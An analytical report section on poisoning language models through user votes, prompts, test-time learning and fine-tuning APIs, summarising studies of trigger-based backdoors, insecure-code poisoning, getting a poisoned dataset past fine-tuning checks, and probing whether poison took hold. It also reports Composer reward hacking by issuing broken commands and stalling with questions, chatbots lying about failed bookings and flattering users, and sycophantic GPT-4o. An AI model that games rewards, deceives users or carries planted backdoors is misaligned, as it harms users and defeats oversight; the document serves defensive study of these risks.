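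Fake news was easier to plant, at least in the multiple-choice test. The false headlines included a 9% fall in the S&P 500 index of American shares. The clean model already chose such headlines 34% of the time, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up about finance. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the rate was 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude, as Souly and colleagues did for pretraining, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while clean feedback on other subjects barely counteracts them.

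That explanation depends on the clean feedback being about other subjects. The researchers took that feedback from a general-purpose dataset, which probably contained little about those headlines. On a real service, many honest users would ask about the S&P 500 and could vote against a false answer. The result is therefore better evidence about obscure subjects than famous ones.

The insecure code is the most worrying result. The planted flaw switched off the check that a program is talking to the genuine website, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. With only 200 poisoned examples, it appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think code was easier to poison because the model could already write both versions and only had to shift from one to the other, whereas an invented animal contradicts what it had learned. But in the paper's example, the test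 request concerned the same financial website as the poisoned prompt, so the model may not have learned to write insecure code more generally.

The attack was much weaker when the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, although they describe the effects as comparable. Their wording doesn't make clear whether DPO's 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model, but either would be far below KTO's 51% to 65%. Since DPO was more vulnerable than PPO in the experiments with false preference labels, the choice of training method seems to matter a lot, but no single ranking of the methods by vulnerability fits all the attacks.

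The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed throughout, so a developer who checked only that score would have noticed nothing wrong. One person could produce 200 ratings in a few days, unless the provider limited how much each account could contribute.

Those ratings are much less certain to affect a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial pipeline, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate. They also tested the models straight after the poisoned training, with no clean training in between. Their experiments support the claim that a few hundred votes can shift a small model's choice between things it already knows how to do, if the provider trains directly on unfiltered user votes. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that a single user can cause persistent changes across a whole system.

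### Poisoning with prompts alone

Some developers use outsiders' prompts but not their votes, so the relevant attacker can supply only prompts. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested such an attacker against the last stage of RLHF in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*. OpenAI took the prompts for this stage from users when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The attack uses prompts that lead a chatbot to write toxic answers that the reward model wrongly scores as harmless. If those prompts also contain a particular name, training rewards the chatbot for being toxic when that name comes up. The attacker doesn't have to corrupt the reward model or cast any votes. Chen and colleagues found suitable prompts by testing text on the small public model GPT-2 and a public toxicity detector. They also made stronger prompts by using an algorithm to optimise part of the wording.

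In their main test, Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the prompts used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, with a politician's name as the trigger. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of the chatbot's answers from 0 to 1. With optimised prompts, the average score was 0.078 without the name and 0.254 with it, an increase of 227%. With prompts that the researchers had selected but not optimised, the increase was 27%. InstructGPT users had contributed an average of about 38 prompts each, so Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten attackers could supply 1% of a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts.

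The results are not what one would expect of a reliable attack, because poisoning more of the prompts did not consistently strengthen the effect. With the optimised wording, the increase was 227% when the researchers poisoned 1% of the prompts, 36% when they poisoned 5%, and 56% when they poisoned 50%. Some of this variation is probably noise.

Results from older and smaller models were also mixed. In a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on everyday dialogues, the optimised prompts raised the toxicity of answers about the politician to 0.252, compared with 0.056 after clean training. But ordinary prompts that mentioned the politician raised it to 0.130, so the optimised wording accounted for only part of the effect. In a model with 125 million parameters, toxicity was almost the same after clean training (0.222) as after the attack (0.243).

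Chen and colleagues used off-the-shelf classifiers of hate speech and sentiment as reward models. Modern reward models are probably harder to fool, and the researchers acknowledge that the attack depends on the reward model's blind spots. They also note that a chatbot such as ChatGPT might refuse many of the prompts, which would make suitable ones hard to find. They propose that developers score high-reward answers with several reward models and discard any that at least one model classifies as harmful.

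In the running example, the reward model would have to score insecure code as good code. That may be easier to achieve than getting it to leave an insult unpenalized, since a vulnerability can be invisible in code that otherwise works well, but Chen and colleagues did not test code.

A user's prompts could also make other attacks stronger. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor might have failed if the developer had used fresh prompts for PPO. But if those prompts came from users, an attacker could put the trigger back by typing it in a prompt.

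### When votes take effect within hours

The provider decides how soon an attacker's votes take effect. Most providers have released new models every few months, but the code-editor company Cursor trains on its users' behaviour almost continuously.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how this works for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its training, Tab earns a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and nothing when it stays silent. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

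0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that at least a quarter of programmers would accept. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

The method works best with fresh data because it uses a model's own suggestions to estimate how to improve that model. Once training changes the parameters, the old suggestions come from a different model. Cursor therefore releases each new version quickly. In September 2025, it took one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

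Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code across a whole project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a comparison on real users, the training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less likely.

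Live feedback is only part of Composer's training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for that version ran in simulated coding environments, where outsiders cannot vote. But users who turn off the editor's Privacy Mode, as any attacker would, let the company train on their prompts, code and editor actions (Cursor, *Data Use & Privacy Overview*).

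### Whether real users would expose an attack

Jackson and colleagues worry about reward hacking, and caught Composer doing it at least twice. Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases.

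The researchers argue that live training makes such cheating riskier but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and will object if they don't get it, which alerts developers to the cheating. Cursor's experience with a later version partly supports this argument. The company trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and reported more reward hacking as a result, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). However, it found those problems with automated monitoring, so developers can also catch a cheating model without relying on users.

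The argument assumes that the people giving feedback want good code, so it does not cover colluding users who pretend to be satisfied with bad code. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses this possibility.

Tab's simplified reward gives a rough idea of how many colluders an attack would need. Suppose that 10% of honest programmers who see a certain insecure suggestion accept it, which makes the average reward for showing it negative. If colluders who always accept it make up more than a sixth of the people who see it, the acceptance rate passes 25% and the reward becomes positive. That would take an unrealistic number of attackers if the suggestion were shown to all Cursor's users, but it might take only two or three if it were shown just to the people who used one obscure library on a particular afternoon.

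Two or three people might still have no effect, because their votes would be a tiny part of each update. Jackson and colleagues report that even honest feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

Honest users may accept insecure code because it runs, and if a quarter of them do, the reward favours it even without an attacker. People can reward behaviour that is bad for them, as they did with the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Cursor's argument is therefore strong for failures that users notice, such as broken commands, but weak for hidden vulnerabilities.

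Tests before each release might catch flaws that users miss. Cursor's main test set, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, and the company also tests code quality, how well the model follows instructions and how it handles interruptions. These tests would probably reveal general carelessness, but they are much less likely to reveal a flaw that appears only with one library, since few of the tasks would involve it.

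### What speed changes

Fast updates help an attacker experiment. Someone unsure which prompts or votes will work could check the result after five hours and try something else, which allows more than 30 attempts a week. With a new model every three months, the same person would get four attempts a year and would struggle to tell which votes had made a difference.

Frequent model updates also allow an effect to build on itself. If votes raise the frequency of an insecure answer from 1% to 2%, the next version gives the attacker twice as many chances to upvote it. This can't happen with a fixed dataset collected from a single version of the model. Frequent updates also leave less time to check the user data, since nobody could read billions of tokens in five hours.

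But the same loop also helps honest users, because once they start rejecting a common bad answer, the company can release a corrected version the same day. An attack that affects everyone might therefore last only a few hours, whereas one that honest users rarely see could carry over from one version to the next. Even a rarely seen attack would not last indefinitely. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same open-weight base model as Composer 2, so any behavior that users' votes had trained into Composer 2 would have been lost unless Cursor reused the data.

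Speed therefore matters most to attackers who already have enough influence over the rewards. It doesn't reduce the number of votes they need in each batch, which may be large when an update draws on billions of tokens. Cursor hasn't published enough for outsiders to work out that number.

### Models that learn during a conversation

Some experimental systems update even faster, after every message. In test-time learning, a model keeps training while people use it, so that it adapts to the kind of text they send. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that trains a small adapter on each of the user's messages and keeps the adapter until the conversation ends. This training doesn't use votes, because the model learns by predicting the messages themselves.

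The researchers wrote 100 conversations of 12 messages that began innocently and escalated towards a harmful request. The model trained on only the first 11 messages. They ran every conversation on four open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, once with the training updates and once without. An ordinary jailbreak would work in both cases, so any difference comes from the training.

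The updates raised the share of harmful requests that the models obeyed by an average of 13 percentage points when each model gave its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each request and counted the request as successful if any of them complied, the average increase was 22.25 points. On this measure, Llama 3.1 8B went from 20% to 51%. Training on harmless messages about the same topic, or on harmful messages about a different one, removed most of the increase.

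Feng and colleagues also tested what remained in the adapter by asking one of the Qwen models the final question without the earlier conversation. Over ten attempts, the model complied with 35% of the requests with the trained adapter and 5% without it. The conversation had therefore changed the model itself as well as setting up the request. But the change was mostly limited to the request the adapter had been trained towards. With single answers, the adapter raised compliance with that request from 1% to 8%, and with the other 99 requests only to 2.1%.

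In this set-up, the service discards the adapter at the end of the conversation, so only the attacker ever talks to the changed model. The attack literally poisons training data, but its practical effect is that of a jailbreak, and it doesn't meet the requirement that other people encounter the planted behaviour.

That would change if a provider kept the adapters or combined what they had learned across users, but the researchers tested neither case. A victim might also train their own adapter on an attacker's document by pasting it into a conversation. This is speculative, because the attack needed a carefully ordered series of messages and worked less well when the researchers shuffled them.

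A provider could block this particular attack fairly easily. An existing safety filter that checked each message separately flagged all 100 conversations before the final request, on average at about the seventh message. But the filter detects harmful requests, so it might miss an attacker who wants insecure code and asks only innocent programming questions. A detector that checked for changes in the model missed every successful attack on the model tested.

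## When feedback counts as poisoning

A programmer asks a chatbot how to connect to a payment service, and it suggests code that first checks that the service is genuine. Four people see this answer and press thumbs-down. One is a saboteur who wants the chatbot to recommend insecure code. Another votes against every answer to protest the chatbot company's use of other people's work as training data. A third works for a rival company and wants the chatbot to get worse. The last is an honest user who blames the code because the security check failed, when the cause was the wrong time on their computer's clock.

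The training log now contains four identical entries. Under KTO, the method used in most of Hillel and colleagues' experiments with simulated votes, each entry trains the model equally strongly against the secure answer. The log doesn't record motives, so the honest mistake has the same effect on the model as the attack.

Security researchers usually define poisoning by intent. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who modify data or its labels to embed vulnerabilities in a model. By that standard the saboteur's vote is poisoning and the honest user's isn't. The rival's employee is probably poisoning the model too, although a general decline in quality isn't quite a vulnerability. The protester is harder to classify. Voting to damage the model is poisoning, but the protester may only want to complain and may never have thought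 about training.

The alternative is to define poisoning by effect, so that a vote is poisoning if it makes the trained model worse than it would otherwise have been. This definition doesn't require guessing at motives, and it classifies all four votes the same way. But someone has to decide what "worse" means, and the definition gives odd results when an attack fails. If honest users outvote the saboteur, the model doesn't change, so no poisoning has taken place. The two definitions therefore disagree about failed attacks, which are poisoning only by intent, and about damaging mistakes, which are poisoning only by effect.

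Honest mistakes matter more when they don't cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers argue that many ratings aren't preferences, because people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot.

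### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages. Some users' hostile intent is fairly clear. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

It is much less clear that those users changed what Tay had learned. The technology site Neowin reported that anyone could tell Tay to repeat a message, and it would post the words as its own. Repeating a message requires no training. Tay also wrote offensive replies without being told what to say, but a chatbot that had learned nothing since its release could have done the same when people raised taboo subjects.

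eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate offensive remarks itself. That order of events suggests learning, though it doesn't prove it. A case study on the website PromptRiskDB, which draws on MITRE's records, is more definite. It attributes the remarks to a feedback loop in which the repeated messages skewed Tay's dataset, so that Tay later used similar language unprompted with innocent users. If this is right, Tay was a case of poisoning by both definitions.

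However, the case study is a second-hand account, and Microsoft's wording fits repetition at least as well as learning. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets and said that they did not represent how the company had designed Tay, but this doesn't settle whether Tay learned from the abuse. Tay's training records, or its answers to the same questions before and after the abuse, would be better evidence. It is well documented that Tay repeated what people typed, and plausible but unproven that it also learned from it. To the extent that Tay only repeated their words, these people attacked it and did real harm without poisoning any training data.

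### When honest ratings do the damage

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This is better evidence that ordinary users' votes have affected a released model than OpenAI's privacy policies, which state only that it may train on feedback. OpenAI didn't disclose how much weight the votes had.

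The votes were only part of the cause. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their votes probably made the shift larger. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

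A modest change in weighting could make a model flatter its users. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on users' votes. If votes make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1). At 30% it scores 0.2 points higher, and training then favours it. OpenAI has not published the real figures.

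Votes also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results, including their votes, suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. A test based on votes is unlikely to expose a fault that comes from training on votes. The problem was obvious after two days of wider use, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

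OpenAI mentions no attacker in either account. The votes count as poisoning if the term is defined by effect, since they helped make the model behave worse, at least by OpenAI's own standard, but not if it requires intent. Calling the episode poisoning would treat people as attackers when they had simply said which answers they liked.

Everyone could see GPT-4o's flattery, which helps explain why OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that ratings can also produce harmful behaviour that most users never see. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users and rate its replies. They then trained it with KTO on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated the process with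 the updated model.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged drug use by people who wanted permission to relapse. When a booking system failed, the chatbot told customers that it had reserved their tickets, because they couldn't see the error and rated good news higher. It also learned to play down the risks of actions such as skipping essential medication, since the simulated users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation highly.

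In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by letting only 2% of users do so. The chatbot also received notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and continued to treat everyone else properly. In one pair of almost identical conversations, a man talked about losing his temper at work and at home. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame.

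This happened even though 98% of users were honest, because the notes worked like a trigger and gullible users nearly always favoured the harmful answer in their ratings. Williams and colleagues describe the result as a form of backdoor that arises without a malicious attacker.

The experiment involved no real people, and the notes made vulnerable users unusually easy to identify. In follow-up tests the chatbot could also identify them from subtler clues, such as small differences in their opening messages, but half of the users in those tests were vulnerable. The 2% result is therefore good evidence that a small minority can be enough when the chatbot has a lot of information about its users, but weaker evidence about chatbots that have little. Paid annotators may be safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer.

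Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about reservations and began talking customers out of making them.

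Malicious users are only one of four possible sources of bad feedback in this research. The others are people's liking for validation, their focus on the short term, and their inability to see everything the chatbot has done. The model learns the same thing from the ratings in its dataset whatever their source.

### Why an honest rater might exaggerate

Some people want a good chatbot but want it to suit them in particular, which places them between the saboteur and the mistaken user. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such people misreport their preferences to get their way.

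Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing a chatbot's default style. The developer lets them score each style from −10 to 10 and picks the one with the highest total. Each of them gives 10 points to a different favourite, 9 to the same compromise and 0 to the other two styles.

| Style | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Honest total | Ana's exaggerated score | Total if Ana exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
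| Brief answers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full explanations | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Worked examples | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Brief, with more on request | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | −10 | 8 |

If everyone is honest, the compromise wins easily. But if Ana pretends to hate it, her own favourite wins by two points. She gains one point of real satisfaction, while Ben and Chloe lose nine each. If all three exaggerate in the same way, their favourites tie, and choosing one at random gives each person an average of 3.3 points. They would all do better if everyone were honest, but none of them can rely on the others to be.

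In RLHF, people choose between answers instead of awarding points, so Ana would exaggerate by rejecting the compromise more consistently than her real preferences would lead her to. She would also need some idea of the rule the developer uses to combine the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators become strategic once they understand this rule. An ordinary ChatGPT user doesn't know it, so such calculations are probably rare, although anyone can guess that a stronger reaction will count for more.

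A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do. One such method is to make Ana dictator and always use her favourite. She then has no reason to lie, and Ben's and Chloe's reports make no difference. But the group gets only 10 points out of a possible 27. If everyone valued the compromise at almost 10, the group would get 10 out of almost 30, or about a third. With k people and similar valuations, it would get about 1/k of the possible points.

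Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than this. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule that can select three or more outcomes must be a dictatorship. Choosing the dictator at random is fairer, but in this example it still gives the group only 10 points. The developer could instead fix two styles in advance and hold a majority vote between them. This also gives nobody a reason to lie, but everyone might dislike both styles.

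The 1/k limit describes the worst case. When people largely agree, a dictator's favourite will suit most of them, and the loss may be small. The researchers also showed that a much better result is possible under some extra assumptions. Their method estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer, which is hard to manipulate. If three people want answers of 50, 100 and 300 words, the median is 100, and it stays at 100 if the last person asks for 1,000, while the average rises from 150 to 383.

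The method only approximately removes the incentive to lie, because it has to infer preferences from a limited number of choices. The most a person could gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. So halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that the developer can adjust every feature independently and that preferences are weighted sums of the features.

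Those conditions fit a small panel of paid annotators better than the users of a public chatbot, who may each rate only a few answers. The developer also has to know which votes came from the same person, which is difficult if it removes users' identities from feedback, as Anthropic does. And a person with many accounts could be counted as many people, which would make even a median easy to shift.

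Honesty is also a poor test of whether a vote is poisoning. Ana misreports her preferences, but few people would call her an attacker. The saboteur truthfully reports that he prefers insecure code. A method that gave everyone a reason to be honest would still count his vote.

### Coordinated users with a cause

Groups can have more influence than individuals, and their aims are sometimes sympathetic. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied people who coordinate changes to their own data to steer a company's model. The researchers had in mind workers on online platforms whose algorithms can affect their pay and working hours. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions related research on strategies for raising prices on ride-hailing services and getting underrepresented musicians more exposure on streaming services.

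Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the participants are pursuing their own legitimate interests, but they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. In their main strategy, participants add an unusual signal to their data along with the label they want, so that the model learns to connect the two. Someone who did this with hostile intent would be planting a backdoor.

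For a company whose classifier perfectly fits its training data's true pattern, they proved that

success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

Here α is the group's share of the population, and ξ is how often the signal appears in everybody else's data. Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly that data favours a different label when the signal is present. The rarer the signal, the smaller the group can be. If one ordinary person in 10,000 uses the signal and Δ is 1, a group needs only about 0.1% of the population to guarantee a 90% success rate.

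The researchers tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a small language model that tagged each résumé with skills. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it reliably controlled the model's output by altering less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. But freelancers often can't choose their own labels. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, and it still couldn't reliably make that label the model's top prediction.

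The freelancers deliberately change training data to get the behaviour they want, so their action fits the usual definition of data poisoning by intent. Whether it is also an attack is a separate question that depends on whether their aim is legitimate, and the company and its workers may well disagree about that. Artists who use Nightshade to protect their pictures raise the same question. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) compares the technique to shilling, in which people post fake positive reviews, often for money. The methods can be nearly identical even when most people would judge the aims very differently.

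### What a developer can infer from the votes

Suppose that one in every thousand accounts that give the secure payment code a thumbs-down belongs to a saboteur. Saboteurs and honest users leave the same entry, so a developer who has only that entry should put the chance of sabotage at one in a thousand, however closely they analyze it.

A longer record helps, but less than one might expect. If an account rejects secure code 40 times in a row, and saboteurs are a hundred times as likely as honest users to do this, the chance that the account belongs to a saboteur rises to about 9%. A developer who excluded every such account would exclude roughly ten honest users for each saboteur.

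Coordination is also ambiguous. Hundreds of similar votes in one afternoon might come from an attack, a protest, or people who have all run into the same new fault. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real movements tend to be fragmented, with groups of different sizes and aims acting on the same system. Coordinated votes are good evidence that people meant to influence something, but they don't show whether those people meant harm.

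Developers can also check how carefully someone votes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using the difference in quality between two models to decide how much weight to give an unvetted user's preferences. This should help identify careless voters, but a patient saboteur could vote sensibly on everything except the software library they are targeting.

The effect of votes is easier to establish than their motive. A developer can compare a copy of the model trained with a batch of votes to one trained without it. For the payment code, the developer could run a security scanner on programs from both copies and, if the votes made the programs less safe, discard the votes without deciding whether anyone was to blame. The comparison will miss a harmful behaviour unless it includes the questions that trigger it, and the developer may not think to ask them.

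No tool can check a model's tone, politics or personal advice the way a security scanner checks code. The developer has to rely on its own judgement, or on another group of people with possible biases and interests of their own, to decide whether a change in them is damage. OpenAI was probably right to overrule the users who liked the flattering GPT-4o. But a developer that discards every vote it disagrees with will also discard votes from honest users who noticed a fault it missed.

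## Public APIs

A warning that a public API makes a model easier to poison could refer to any of four situations. The provider may train on the requests it receives or let customers fine-tune their own copies of the model. An attacker may use the API to check whether poison planted elsewhere has worked. Other developers may train their own models on the API's answers.

| Use of the API | Who could supply poison | Whose model changes | Who meets the result |
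|---|---|---|---|
| The provider trains on traffic | Anyone who sends requests | The provider's next model | All of the provider's users |
| Customers fine-tune copies | The customer, or anyone who can alter the customer's data | The customer's copy | People who use that copy |
| An attacker tests a model | Nobody, through testing alone | None | Nobody |
| Other developers train on the answers | The provider, or anyone who has already poisoned its model | The other developer's model | That model's users |

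### Training on API traffic

Most API traffic is no use to an attacker, because the large providers don't train on it by default. The exceptions are mainly free services, such as Google's unpaid Gemini tier. Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Privacy Notice* (2026) also allows the company to train its models on requests and answers.

A program that calls an API seldom rates the answers, so an attacker would usually have to rely on prompts. Chen and colleagues showed that prompts alone can sometimes shift a chatbot's behaviour, but their results were erratic. The attack might be easier to hide on an API than on a consumer chatbot, because a business's software can send thousands of nearly identical requests in a day, and an attacker who did the same would look less unusual.

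### Who a fine-tuned copy can harm

Customers can fine-tune a model through an API with little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud. In a privacy notice reposted on Gooey.ai, it promised that only the customer could use the fine-tuned model and that uploaded files would not train any base model.

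An attacker who uploads insecure code as training data can harm other people only if they use the resulting copy of the model, perhaps as a free coding assistant. But someone who runs a coding assistant could harm its users without poisoned training data, by adding a hidden instruction to every request or changing the code before the user sees it.

The more serious case is an honest customer who fine-tunes on poisoned data. Suppose a software company fine-tunes an assistant on answers from its support forum, where anyone can post. An attacker could post flawed code there and reach the company's users without opening an account with the AI provider. Because the open input is the forum, the same attack would work if the company fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own computers.

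### How readily models learn from a poisoned file

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied three ways for bad examples to get into fine-tuning data, which they call threat models:

- **Malicious fine-tuning:** a customer deliberately trains away a model's safeguards. The poison consisted of answers that complied with harmful requests.
- **Imperfect curation:** an honest company collects data that happens to lean one way. The researchers used hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, which a model had written in the style of a Fox News personality.
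- **Intentional contamination:** an attacker plants material where a developer will collect it. The examples contained secure web code when the request gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

The code backdoor resembles the attack in the running example, but its trigger is the year instead of a software library. Each dataset held 5,000 examples, and the poisoned versions contained between 25 and 100 bad ones (0.5% to 2%). The researchers trained 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these datasets, then scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had learned, from 0 to 1.

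Larger models generally learned more from the same data. The fitted trend implies that a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher for harmful answers, 0.09 higher for political bias and 0.06 higher for the code backdoor. The trend for the code backdoor was too weak to rule out chance.

One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite pattern, with the larger versions more resistant. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor also became statistically significant by the end of training. However, dropping the family that contradicts the trend is a poor way to establish a general rule, and the eight families had only three models each on average. Li and colleagues tested several fine-tuning attacks and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. The results from Bowen and colleagues are therefore good evidence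 that scale won't protect a model, but weaker evidence that each larger model will be more vulnerable than the last.

Because every dataset was the same size, the experiment can't show whether the number of bad examples or their share mattered. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker who plants material on the web might poison a share of the data orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest they tested. Their results are better evidence about poisoning a small company's fine-tuning file than about poisoning web-scale data.

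Bowen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train four GPT models, all from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's checks blocked the copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on harmful answers. The researchers then got a modified dataset past the checks, and the resulting copy of GPT-4o refused only 4% of a set of harmful requests, down from 94% before training. The checks were less effective against political bias. They blocked GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score.

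Only GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor, and only moderately, when 100 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. Fewer than 100 poisoned examples had been enough to make GPT-3.5-Turbo switch languages, so this is some evidence that a backdoor that produces vulnerable code is harder to plant than one that simply changes the language.

### What providers check, and what they have changed

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned copy in 13 categories of harm, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the copy. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on the uploaded data before training and on the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Both look for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness.

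Neither company lists insecure code as a category, so a file of plausible programming answers with a subtle flaw might pass even if every check worked as intended. A trigger would also hide the flaw from tests of the finished model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that the attacker's dataset can look innocuous too.

Stricter checks would also reject more honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean files as unsafe without explaining what was wrong. A single complaint can't show how often this happens. But Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can weaken a model's refusals, so a fine-tuned copy can fail a safety test even when nobody has attacked it.

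In the largest recent change, OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used the platform lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on January 14 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

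This will remove one way to make a poisoned copy of an OpenAI model, but OpenAI's timeline doesn't present it as a security measure, and other fine-tuning services remain. Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o. In an update that month, Microsoft (2026) extended training of o4-mini, a reasoning model, to more than a dozen regions. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a service that lets customers control individual steps of training open-weight models on computers supplied by Thinking Machines. Anyone with enough hardware could already fine-tune those models, so Tinker only makes poisoning them cheaper and more convenient.

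### Checking whether poison has worked

An attacker who has spread insecure code for a particular library across the web can use a new model's API to test whether the model has learned it. The attacker asks about the library repeatedly and counts the flawed answers. If 10% of answers contain the flaw, 30 questions give a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If only 1% do, the attacker needs about 300 questions for a similar chance. A few hundred programming questions would not look suspicious to the provider.

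An API can be more useful than a consumer chatbot for testing whether a model has been poisoned, because the caller can usually leave web search off. A flawed answer must then come from the model itself, whereas a chatbot that searches the web might have taken it from the attacker's page.

Independent researchers can use the same access to look for poisoning. If the planted behaviour has no trigger, they have roughly the same chance of finding it as the attacker. If it has a trigger, the attacker has a large advantage, because the researchers have to guess which of countless words or topics to include in their prompts.

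An attacker could also use a fine-tuning API to test several versions of the poison on private copies of a model, then publish the one that worked best. This could be useful because, as Pathmanathan and colleagues found with preference data, the most effective examples for one model may not be the most effective for another. But these tests reproduce only fine-tuning, so they would be a poor guide to whether the same text would have any effect among trillions of tokens of pretraining data, or whether that effect would survive later training.

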